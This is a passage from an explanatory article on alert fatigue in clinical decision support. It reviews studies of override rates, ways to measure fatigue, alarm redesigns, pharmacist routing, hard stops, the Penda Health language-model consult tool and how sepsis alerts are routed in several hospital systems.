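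The drug warnings were little use for testing either explanation, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall. Even nurse practitioners, who accepted them more than four times as often as physicians, accepted only 0.9%.

Clinicians who received more drug warnings per encounter accepted reminders more often, which does not fit simple overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take, explains this.

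### When another reminder lowers the total

If the 30% figure describes cause and effect, a hospital can add so many reminders that clinicians act on fewer of them in total. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when each encounter brings only one, and each added reminder multiplies the acceptance rate by 0.7. With *n* reminders per encounter, the number accepted in 100 encounters is

100 × *n* × 0.4 × 0.7^(*n*−1)

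| Reminders per encounter | Acceptance rate | Accepted per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |

The total number of accepted reminders peaks at three reminders per encounter. A fourth adds another chance of acceptance, but it reduces attention to the other three enough that the total falls. With six, the clinician accepts no more reminders than with one and dismisses 560.

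The starting rate of 40% does not affect where the peak falls. If each added reminder multiplies acceptance by *r*, going from *n* reminders to *n* + 1 raises the total only while *n* is less than *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). For *r* = 0.7 this limit is 2.3, so a third reminder raises the total and a fourth does not. The peak would come at two reminders if *r* were 0.60 and at five if it were 0.82, the two ends of the confidence interval. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per encounter, which could be slightly too many or well below the peak.

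The calculation also assumes that a given clinician would accept more reminders after the hospital removed some, which a comparison between clinicians cannot prove. Clinicians who average four reminders per encounter may have patients with more overdue care, and their extra reminders may be less relevant. Ignoring reminders may also increase their number. If a doctor ignores a reminder about a cholesterol test, the test stays overdue and the reminder can return at the next visit. Doctors who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even if the number did not affect their attention.

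Other evidence on volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review and a later study that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. They also cite a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. Recipients' odds of remembering the content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. That result is more convincing than a comparison of clinicians because the trial used random assignment, but it measured memory of messages rather than action on alerts.

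### Following the same physicians over time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same physicians as their alerts increase. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, did this at UCLA Health in Los Angeles with a single passive alert, which appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested depression. Between September 2017 and February 2021, it appeared in 55,649 office visits to 418 physicians. The researchers counted a response when a physician used the alert to add a diagnosis, open further guidance or record what they had done about the result.

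For well over a year, physicians' monthly response rate to the depression alert stayed between 50% and 60%. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and response to the depression alert then declined gradually over many months. The slow decline suggests that physicians were worn down by their accumulated experience of alerts in general. Response would have started falling earlier if they had become desensitised to the depression alert, and would have dropped suddenly in June if the cause were purely overload.

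The pattern was similar after adjustment for differences between patients and physicians. Physicians who had seen fewer than 125 alerts of any kind (apart from drug warnings) in the previous 90 days responded 39% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had seen 125 to 333 and 20% for those who had seen more than 720. The number of other alerts in the same visit made less difference. Physicians responded 35% of the time when there were none and 30% when there were three or more.

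If all alerts behaved like this one, responses would not peak at three alerts per visit. Four alerts with a 30% response rate produce about 119 responses per 100 visits, compared with 35 from a single alert. The drawback would appear in the following weeks, as the extra alerts added to each physician's 90-day total. This supports the concern that false alerts about one patient slow the response to the next.

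The results barely changed when Murad and colleagues compared each physician only with the same physician at other times, so lasting differences between attentive and inattentive physicians cannot explain them. But physicians who see more patients also see more alerts, so the 90-day count partly measures how busy they are. The analysis also did not adjust for the date, so other changes during those years could have contributed to the decline.

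Response to a different alert, which flagged patients who might qualify for a clinical trial, did fade by itself. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians who received these alerts. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, the response rate started at about 50% and fell by 2.7% every two weeks. That pace would halve the rate in about a year. After 36 weeks it was still between 30% and 40%, and Ancker and colleagues put it at about 35%.

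Desensitisation would produce this pattern, but with recruitment alerts it could also arise without any loss of attention. Physicians may decide early that a trial does not suit their patients, or approach the most willing patients first. In a later heart failure trial, *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, 216 clinicians received 1,191 recruitment alerts and enrolled 23 of 145 eligible admissions. Half of the enrolled patients had set off at most two alerts before they joined, so most of the repeated alerts concerned patients who were never enrolled. On days when clinicians received one of these alerts, they also received a median of 28 unrelated ones.

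### From not noticing to reflexive clicking

Records show which button a doctor clicked, but not whether the doctor read the alert first. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025. They sorted the answers by the steps people go through when they handle information: noticing it, recognising it, working out what it means and acting on it. Attention could fail at any of these steps.

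Some alerts went unnoticed, mostly passive ones but also interruptive ones. One doctor described alerts as "part of the furniture" and expected to miss at least one notice that a patient's medication order was about to expire.

More often, doctors noticed an alert but read only enough of it to recognise the type. They relied on the title, colour or layout, or expected the alert because of the order they had just entered. Many believed they did this quickly and accurately, and they did not feel fatigued by it. This is risky because different warnings can look the same, as allergy and drug-interaction warnings often did.

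With repetition, doctors also stopped considering what an alert meant for each patient. One doctor read a warning properly the first time, but by the next day had forgotten which drugs it named and remembered only that it was not relevant. A doctor who remembers only that could easily mistake a new and dangerous interaction for the old harmless one and dismiss it.

Finally, clicking alerts away became automatic. One doctor compared it to whack-a-mole, in which the aim is to get rid of everything as fast as possible. A mistake or a change of role could break the habit, but it tended to return once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

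Other doctors found alerts tiring because they read them. When a warning was unclear, they had to stop and search the record, and they lost track of what they had been doing. Some eventually began to dismiss such alerts quickly to save effort. A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it may therefore feel less tired than a colleague who reads each one carefully.

The doctors' accounts touch on every proposed cause. The doctors rarely complained about volume alone. They objected to alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived together (up to ten in a single encounter, according to one doctor), which agrees with the New York records. One compared constant repetition to crying wolf, and some had come to distrust alerts in general. Another doctor thought that a new font or colour would not hold attention for long once an alert had appeared 20 times in a day.

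The interviews also suggest a cause that the record studies could not detect. New doctors learned how to treat alerts by watching colleagues sigh and click them away. A doctor can therefore start to ignore alerts before receiving enough of them to be overloaded, desensitised or misled.

The sample was small, the doctors volunteered, and Newton and colleagues did not compare the doctors' accounts with records of what they clicked. People also cannot describe alerts they never noticed. As far as the researchers knew, all the alerts came from fixed rules, so the interviews do not cover risk scores.

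### Alerts from wearable monitors

Wearable monitors can increase both the number of alerts and the share that are false. On a general ward, nurses usually measure vital signs every four to six hours. A patch or wristband measures them continuously, and movement or a loose sensor can produce readings that look like deterioration.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. Of the 48 that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and four a mixture. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant real deterioration. In some studies, staff switched alarms off or avoided using them because nurses had been unable to keep up with them before.

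The devices helped staff recognise deterioration sooner in 33 of the 39 studies that examined this, and some detected sepsis five to nine hours earlier. Earlier detection helps patients only if nurses still respond to the alerts.

Trust in the alerts recovered when software filtered out false readings. In some studies, changes to thresholds and timing removed more than 90% of alerts and reduced fatigue. Distrust and overload can each explain such a recovery, because the changes made alerts both fewer and more accurate, but desensitisation cannot easily explain it. The counts are only a rough guide, because Shaw and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and nearly a third of them were pilots.

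### What override rates hide

Researchers often use the override rate as a stand-in for alert fatigue, partly because record systems log it automatically. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. They estimated that prescribers override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

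The share of overrides that the studies judged inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%, so a high override rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

Two studies led by Karen Nanji show that comparing override rates can mislead, because the study with the higher rate also found a larger share of overrides appropriate. That study covered three years of drug alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Livernois reports in *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients* that prescribers overrode 73.3% of the alerts and that 60% of the overrides were appropriate. (The 75% in the headline applies only to some types of alert.) In an earlier study of outpatient practices in the Boston area, prescribers overrode 52% of more than 157,000 alerts, and 53% of those overrides were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's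 *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*.

Caregivers overrode 73.3% of alerts in the hospital and 52% in the outpatient practices, a gap of 21 percentage points. The gap was only about five points for inappropriate overrides, which made up about 29% of all alerts in the hospital (40% of 73.3%) and about 24% in the outpatient practices (47% of 52%).

The type of alert made a much larger difference. In the hospital, 98% of overrides were appropriate for duplicate-drug warnings and 96.5% for allergy warnings, but only 2.2% for warnings about patients' kidney function. Prescribers needed to pay more attention to the kidney warnings. A hospital that pressed them to accept more alerts to lower its overall override rate would mostly be asking them to follow bad advice on duplicates and allergies.

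Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, explain how such differences can help diagnose the problem. If prescribers override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, they are probably dismissing alerts without regard to content, which suggests fatigue. If the rates differ, prescribers are probably still telling alerts apart, although they may misjudge some. In the outpatient study, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Prescribers may have underestimated those interactions in particular, in which case stating the danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

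Even prescribers who often override alerts can be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

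The logs can also misstate what prescribers did. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. In 60% of the overrides, they gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, they followed the advice even though the log recorded a dismissal. But a reason picked from a menu is weak evidence of what happened next. One of the Australian doctors said nobody knew how to answer some alerts, so people chose whatever seemed to make sense.

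An alert can also be wrongly counted as a success when a physician cancels an order in response and later enters it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians did this, so it counted an alert as overridden if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours.

Response time is also hard to interpret. A doctor who closes a warning in one second may have ignored it or recognised it correctly, and one who spends 20 seconds on it may be thinking about the patient or trying to understand a badly written message.

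### Measuring fatigue itself

Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition of alert fatigue with explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. They found one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. By that definition, a nurse who receives many useful alerts and answers them all would count as fatigued. Only three of the reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

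Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital would first judge each response against explicit clinical criteria, so that a justified override counts as appropriate and a careless acceptance does not. It would record the rate over an initial period, then keep tracking it and adjust for other influences, such as seasonal workload. A lasting decline after adjustment would indicate fatigue, and its size would show how severe the fatigue was. They describe the proposal as hypothetical, and it still needs testing.

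Measuring the rate of appropriate responses would correct the main fault of override rates, but a single combined rate could hide alert fatigue when most alerts are false. Suppose staff receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 require action. At first they act on 80 of those 100 and correctly dismiss 810 of the other 900, so 89% of their responses are appropriate. A year later they dismiss every alert. The rate rises to 90% because they now correctly dismiss all 900 false alerts, even though they also dismiss the 100 that require action. Hospitals would have to track responses to those 100 alerts separately.

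A low starting acceptance rate can also hide fatigue. The New York clinicians already accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings when the study began, so a hospital that started measuring at that point would find little decline and might conclude that nobody was fatigued. Overload that comes and goes within one busy shift would not show up as a sustained decline either. Judging whether alerts are appropriate also takes a lot of work. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to judge this way, so they used repetition as a rough substitute for irrelevance.

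Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as analysing their responses. A doctor who reads every alert and answers each one correctly would have a perfect record on the measure Ray and colleagues propose, even if they ended the shift exhausted.

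## Sending fewer and less disruptive alerts

A hospital can start removing the causes of alert fatigue without a perfect way to measure it. It can retire useless alerts, stop repeated ones, delay alarms by a few seconds, or send the information to someone better placed to use it. Any of these changes can also hide or delay an important alert, but researchers have checked for that harm much less often than they have counted the alerts removed. O'Sullivan and colleagues found 18 studies on reducing fatigue from drug-interaction alerts, but few of the studies in their review examined patient outcomes.

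### Retiring and repairing alerts

Switching off an alert is technically easy, but few people want to be responsible for it. If a patient is later harmed, a missing warning is easier to identify as a cause than an excess of alerts. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, note that safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups often make it hard to justify disabling alerts.

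Some alerts stay in use after they are no longer needed. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes one that the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York State introduced at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. When staff opened the chart of a patient with even one possible symptom, a red pop-up appeared with an instruction to order infection precautions. The hospital had no plan to review or retire the alert, and it stayed in place after shortages of protective equipment ended and the special COVID units closed. By late 2022 it was the most frequent interruptive alert in the health system, appearing about 8,200 times a week.

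Other alerts are worth keeping once someone corrects the rule or the data behind them, and clinicians' complaints can help find the errors. At one US academic hospital, intensive care staff could give "inaccurate warning" as a reason for overriding a drug alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) checked 93 of these overrides against patients' charts. Staff were right to override 40 of 48 allergy alerts and 21 of 30 dose alerts. In one case, the software had matched a heparin allergy to an order for potassium chloride because both products contained saline. In another, the record listed a reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected the allergy list in only one of the 48 cases, so the same false warnings could return with the next order.

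Repeated alerts for the same patient are obvious ones to cut, since the New York clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. Silencing alerts for a set time removes repeats but can also hide a warning when it is needed. Sometimes it is better to use the patient's record to decide which alerts to omit. In 30 of the 40 justified allergy overrides, the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction, and software that checked for this could omit the warning.

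A badly designed button can cause repeat alerts. In October 2022, Rochester added a "not on care team" button so that staff with no part in a patient's care could get past the COVID alert. The button closed the alert without suppressing it, so the alert could return when the same person next opened the chart. Weekly alerts had already been rising, and they rose further after this change.

### Ranking alerts by severity

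Ranking alerts by severity, often called tiering, lets only the most dangerous ones interrupt the doctor. A potentially fatal drug interaction opens a pop-up, while a minor one appears as a note beside the order. Different colours and layouts also help doctors who recognise alerts by their appearance, as many of the Australian junior doctors did.

The evidence for ranking alerts is mixed. Hussain and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues in which ranked interaction alerts raised compliance, but they found no clear advantage for ranking when they compared results across studies. One possible reason is that many interaction lists rank pairs of drugs, while the danger also depends on the patient. Two drugs that raise potassium, for example, are much more dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that hospitals commonly try to solve this problem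 by adding laboratory results and other patient data to their alert rules.

Ranking also fails if too many alerts reach the top level. Rochester's COVID alert was red to mark it as critical, although a single symptom could trigger it. Staff may never read low-ranked notes, so an alert about a dangerous problem can go unseen if it is ranked too low, even though nobody decided to switch it off.

### Waiting for a brief change to pass

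Bedside monitors set off many alarms for changes that correct themselves. *Beyond the beeps*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that monitors at UCSF Health in San Francisco produced an average of 58 low-oxygen alarms per patient per day, half of which resolved within 30 seconds. Delaying the alarms by 30 seconds would prevent that half, but staff would learn of the remaining drops in oxygen 30 seconds later.

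Stanford's children's hospital shortened the delay before its low-oxygen alarm as a child's oxygen saturation fell. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022) lists delays of 60 seconds at 80% to 89% saturation, 30 seconds at 70% to 79%, and 15 seconds at 60% to 69%. Below 60%, the alarm sounded at once. Children whose heart defects keep their oxygen low had separate settings. The hospital also restricted its breathing-rate alarm to rates above 100 breaths a minute, with a separate alarm for breathing that had nearly stopped, and set the alarm for extra heartbeats to sound only at 20 a minute.

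The table shows the average number of alarms per monitored patient per day over four weeks in summer 2019 and four weeks in autumn 2020.

| | Cardiac unit, before | Cardiac unit, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 16.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Breathing rate | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Extra heartbeats | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All three | 25.7 | 8.7 | 19.1 | 6.2 |

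About 60% of the fall in alarms came from oxygen alarms, and most of the rest came from the breathing-rate alarm. The hospital had nearly disabled the breathing-rate alarm, so delays alone achieved less than the total reduction.

The full paper, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024), followed two years later. It covered 1,509 patients and about 2,000 monitored patient days in each of three periods, the last of them two years after the change. The median number of alarms per patient day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit, and the reduction lasted. Rapid response calls, emergency transfers and resuscitations did not increase in either unit. That is reassuring, but such events are uncommon, the study had no comparison group, and the second period fell during the pandemic. Nurses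 said they could respond to alarms better, but families did not report better sleep.

A hospital can also lower the oxygen limit at which the alarm sounds. UCSF found that 70% of its alarms at the old limit of 92% were never followed by a reading below 88%, and that waiting for 88% delayed detection by only 11 seconds. It lowered the limit on two units and reported 70% fewer alarms. At Children's Mercy in Kansas City, 41% of 1.12 million oxygen alarms were for readings of 88% or higher, according to *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital* (2023). But an alarm with a limit of 88% never sounds for a patient who stays at 90% for an hour, while a delayed alarm with the higher limit does. Whether that matters depends on why the patient is in hospital.

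Faster responses could make up for the seconds lost by delaying an alert. In a project report from AHRQ (2024), the US agency that funds research on health care quality, a hospital's changes to its monitoring reduced alarm notifications, and staff then responded faster to simulated critical alarms. Nurses also reported having to delay a response less often.

### Putting the action inside the order

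Rochester first tried to reduce the number of COVID pop-up alerts by requiring two symptoms instead of one. This led to fewer alerts, but the share of admitted patients with symptoms who had precautions ordered fell from 23% to 14%. Rochester eventually replaced the pop-up in emergency, inpatient and urgent care areas.

In March 2023 the hospital moved the prompt to the moment when a clinician ordered a COVID test. If the clinician marked the patient as having symptoms and nobody had ordered precautions, the software added them to the test order. The share of patients with precautions rose to 61%. Precautions, which had followed the test order by an average of 20 minutes, now came about a minute before it. Weekly alerts fell to 1,449. Some remained because outpatient clinics kept the pop-up to identify patients who needed a room quickly.

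Besides removing an interruption, the new design appeared when the clinician was already thinking about COVID and made precautions the default. A passive message on the chart might have done much worse, since the Australian doctors often missed such notices. The measure also suited the new design, because it counted patients whom clinicians had marked as having symptoms on the test order, the same information that activated the panel. Neither the panel nor the count included patients tested before they came to hospital. Even so, 39% of eligible patients had no precautions, and the hospital did not yet know why.

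### Sending drug alerts to pharmacists

Some alerts appear when someone has opened the record for another reason. A junior doctor told Newton and colleagues that updating a patient's resuscitation status was not a priority when opening a chart with a specific goal. The same doctor would have welcomed a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles published between 2007 and 2017 to find alert designs that prescribers accept more often. Of the systems in these articles, 83% interrupted the prescriber with a pop-up. Some studies measured acceptance by counting clicks on the alert, while others searched the chart for a later change to the prescription, so their acceptance rates are not directly comparable. Three studies used both methods, and searching the chart raised the measured acceptance rate from 26% to 41%, from 40% to 66% and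 from 18% to 47%. Prescribers may dismiss a warning and then lower the dose anyway, although they might have done so without the warning. They may also promise to monitor a patient and not do so. In one study that the review cites, records showed monitoring in only 36% of the cases in which the prescriber had promised it.

The main comparison used only the 22 studies that searched the chart. On average, prescribers accepted 39% of advice from interruptive pop-ups and 62% of advice delivered in other ways. Four of the seven alternatives sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could advise the prescriber. Two used fax or mail, and one let prescribers request a check. Fitting alerts to the roles of pharmacists and prescribers was the only common design that appeared to raise acceptance. The other common designs included ranking, shortcuts for corrections and mandatory override reasons.

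Hussain and colleagues offer three explanations. A colleague can give advice politely, whereas some pop-ups used large red capitals and took several clicks to close. Prescribers already consult pharmacists about drugs, so sending alerts to pharmacists fits an existing division of work and leaves prescribers free to think about the rest of the case. Pharmacists also discard irrelevant alerts before anyone else sees them.

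If pharmacists discard many alerts, acceptance can rise without any improvement in prescribing. Suppose the software produces 100 alerts and prescribers who see them all change 20 prescriptions. If a pharmacist instead discards 70 alerts and passes on 30, prescribers might still change the same 20 prescriptions. Acceptance would then rise from 20% to 67% if researchers counted only the advice that prescribers received. Prescribers would be interrupted 70 fewer times, but patients would gain nothing directly and the pharmacist would have read 100 alerts. The comparison also includes only seven alternatives, and those involving pharmacists mostly concerned areas such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where prescribers may be more willing to take advice.

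### Filters that learn from dismissals

Software could in principle do the pharmacist's sorting. A developer collects past alerts and details such as the drug, the dose, the patient's test results and the prescriber's specialty, then trains a model to predict whether the prescriber will dismiss an alert. The system suppresses any alert whose predicted chance of dismissal is above a cut-off, such as 95%. This avoids reviewing thousands of rules by hand, and the filter can show an alert for one patient and suppress it for another when a simple rule would warn about both.

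The central flaw in training a filter on dismissed warnings is that prescribers may have been wrong to dismiss them. Suppose prescribers dismiss 900 of 1,000 warnings about patients' kidney function, and a filter learns to suppress exactly those 900. In Karen Nanji's hospital study, only 2.2% of the overrides of kidney warnings were appropriate. At that rate, the filter would improve the override rate while hiding about 880 warnings that prescribers should have followed.

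Training the filter only on alerts that staff have labelled as wrong would help, but not enough. In the intensive care study, reviewers found that none of the 15 drug-interaction overrides marked "inaccurate warning" was appropriate, and most involved combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Only 22 of the 493 staff who overrode alerts ever used that label, and it accounted for 1% of overrides.

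Once a filter hides a warning, prescribers can no longer accept it, so new data will not show that hiding it was a mistake. A hospital could show prescribers a random sample of the hidden alerts, ask pharmacists to judge them against patients' charts, and exempt the most dangerous drug interactions from filtering. This would bring back some of the manual review that the filter was meant to avoid.

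### When software blocks the order

A hard stop prevents clinicians from dismissing an alert by reflex, because they cannot continue with one click. A trial tested a near-hard stop for the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, Brian Strom, who led the trial, considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

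*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of the block. Starting in August 2006, researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, most of them doctors in training, to the block or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned about the risk. Clinicians in the block group who ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could stop one of the drugs, call the pharmacy, or enter that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians entered that reason only seven times.

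Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have set off a block. Pharmacists' advice did well in the comparison by Hussain and colleagues, but the ten-minute limit put it at a disadvantage here, because a prescription changed after a phone call an hour later did not count. The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily less well, so repetition may have weakened even this forceful design.

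The researchers also checked each month for patients who had gone without treatment they needed, and found four among the 52 whose orders had set off the block. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one and three days late. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months, one month early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because denying the control group such an obviously useful block seemed unfair.

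The records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar also did not know how many bleeds the block had prevented, so they could not tell whether it did more good than harm. The trial did show that the block could stop a patient from getting both drugs together without ensuring that they got the one they needed. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

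### A language model that checks consultations

A language model can read free text, so it can check parts of a consultation that no rule covers. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built a language-model tool called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda had used fixed rules since 2019, and adherence to guidelines had risen above 90% for the conditions covered, but the rules were too narrow for the variety of patients who came in.

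In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians clicked a button to request feedback. They did so in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which checks every visit in the background. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

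Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda then changed the check to run whenever a clinician finished a field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and clicked elsewhere. But if a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was still typing, the click to acknowledge it counted as leaving the current field. The model then reviewed half-finished notes and could produce another red alert. Engineers fixed this by excluding those clicks. Penda also chose OpenAI's GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice was of little use.

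Penda set the boundaries between alert colours mainly by giving the model written instructions and examples of each level. In the examples, missing vital signs triggered a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much, so Penda relaxed the standard.

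Korom and colleagues, several of whom worked at Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues think clinicians learned to avoid the errors, although Penda was still adjusting the tool in the early weeks. The tool is meant to interrupt clinicians only for serious concerns, so 35% is still a lot.

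In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, so there may have been no difference. Reviewers rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly in the AI group, though antibiotic prescribing was no better. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

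Two weeks may be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited the tool with helping to find an infant's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A child sent home with such a defect might not have visibly worsened within 14 days.

The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert but could leave the plan as it was, and good, timely advice often did not change it.

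## Who receives the alert and whether patients benefit

Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often read good advice and left their plans unchanged, so a correct alert may not help the patient even when someone reads it. Much depends on who receives the alert, because the bedside nurse usually cannot order treatment and the people who can may be on another floor.

Few studies of alerts have measured what happened to patients. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to the end of May 2026 and found nine that compared AI advice in live use with ordinary care for adults in general medicine. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of these was a randomised trial. The nine do not include CONCERN and SCREEN, two of the largest randomised trials of ward alerts.

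### Five routes to the bedside

COMPOSER, a sepsis model at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, alerts the nurse, who chooses a response from a list and, if worried, tells the physician. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. About one in five was true, so a nurse would see a true alert roughly once every three months. Overload is unlikely at that rate, but treatment has to wait until the nurse reaches and convinces a physician.

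TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University, sends its alerts to the treating clinician, who must confirm or reject the suspected sepsis in the patient's record. That clinician can order treatment at once but is also the person most likely to be busy with other patients. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 staff at five Johns Hopkins sites used TREWS in more than 760,000 patient encounters. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared it.

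Kaiser Permanente, a US health system that runs its own hospitals, uses software called the Advance Alert Monitor to score patients every hour. Trained nurses at a remote site review those who cross the threshold and contact the hospital's rapid response team if they are concerned. About 8% of hospitalisations reached the threshold. Ward staff do not receive the alerts that the remote nurses discard, much as prescribers do not receive the drug warnings that pharmacists screen out.

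RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey sends unfiltered alerts straight to the phones of its rapid response teams. These teams have the skills to act, but a false alert can take them away from another patient.

CONCERN shows a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list, where every nurse and prescriber on the team can see it, but does not require anyone to act. The score comes from how nurses document their work. A worried nurse tends to measure vital signs more often than the rules require and to write more notes, and physicians rarely notice that pattern in the record. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe the icon as a way to share the nurse's concern with the rest of the team.

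| System | Who receives the alert | What that person must do | Comparison | Reported effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | Choose a response and escalate to a physician | Before and after, 2 departments | 1.9 percentage points lower than expected |
| TREWS | Treating clinician | Confirm or reject the alert | Prompt and late confirmation, 5 hospitals | 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation |
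| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse | Review the record and contact the response team | Hospitals with and without the programme, 19 hospitals | 16% lower risk within 30 days |
| RWJBarnabas alerts | Rapid response team | Assess the patient | Before and after, 11 hospitals | 18.6%, down from 23.1% |
| CONCERN | Everyone on the care team | Nothing | Units assigned at random, 4 hospitals | 36% lower risk |

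The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the routes, because the systems covered different patients and the studies differed in how well they could separate the alert's effect from other influences.

### Why promptly answered alerts look effective

The 2022 TREWS study analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or about 19% lower in relative terms. Every patient in this analysis had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with late ones, and many factors other than the response could have caused the difference in mortality.

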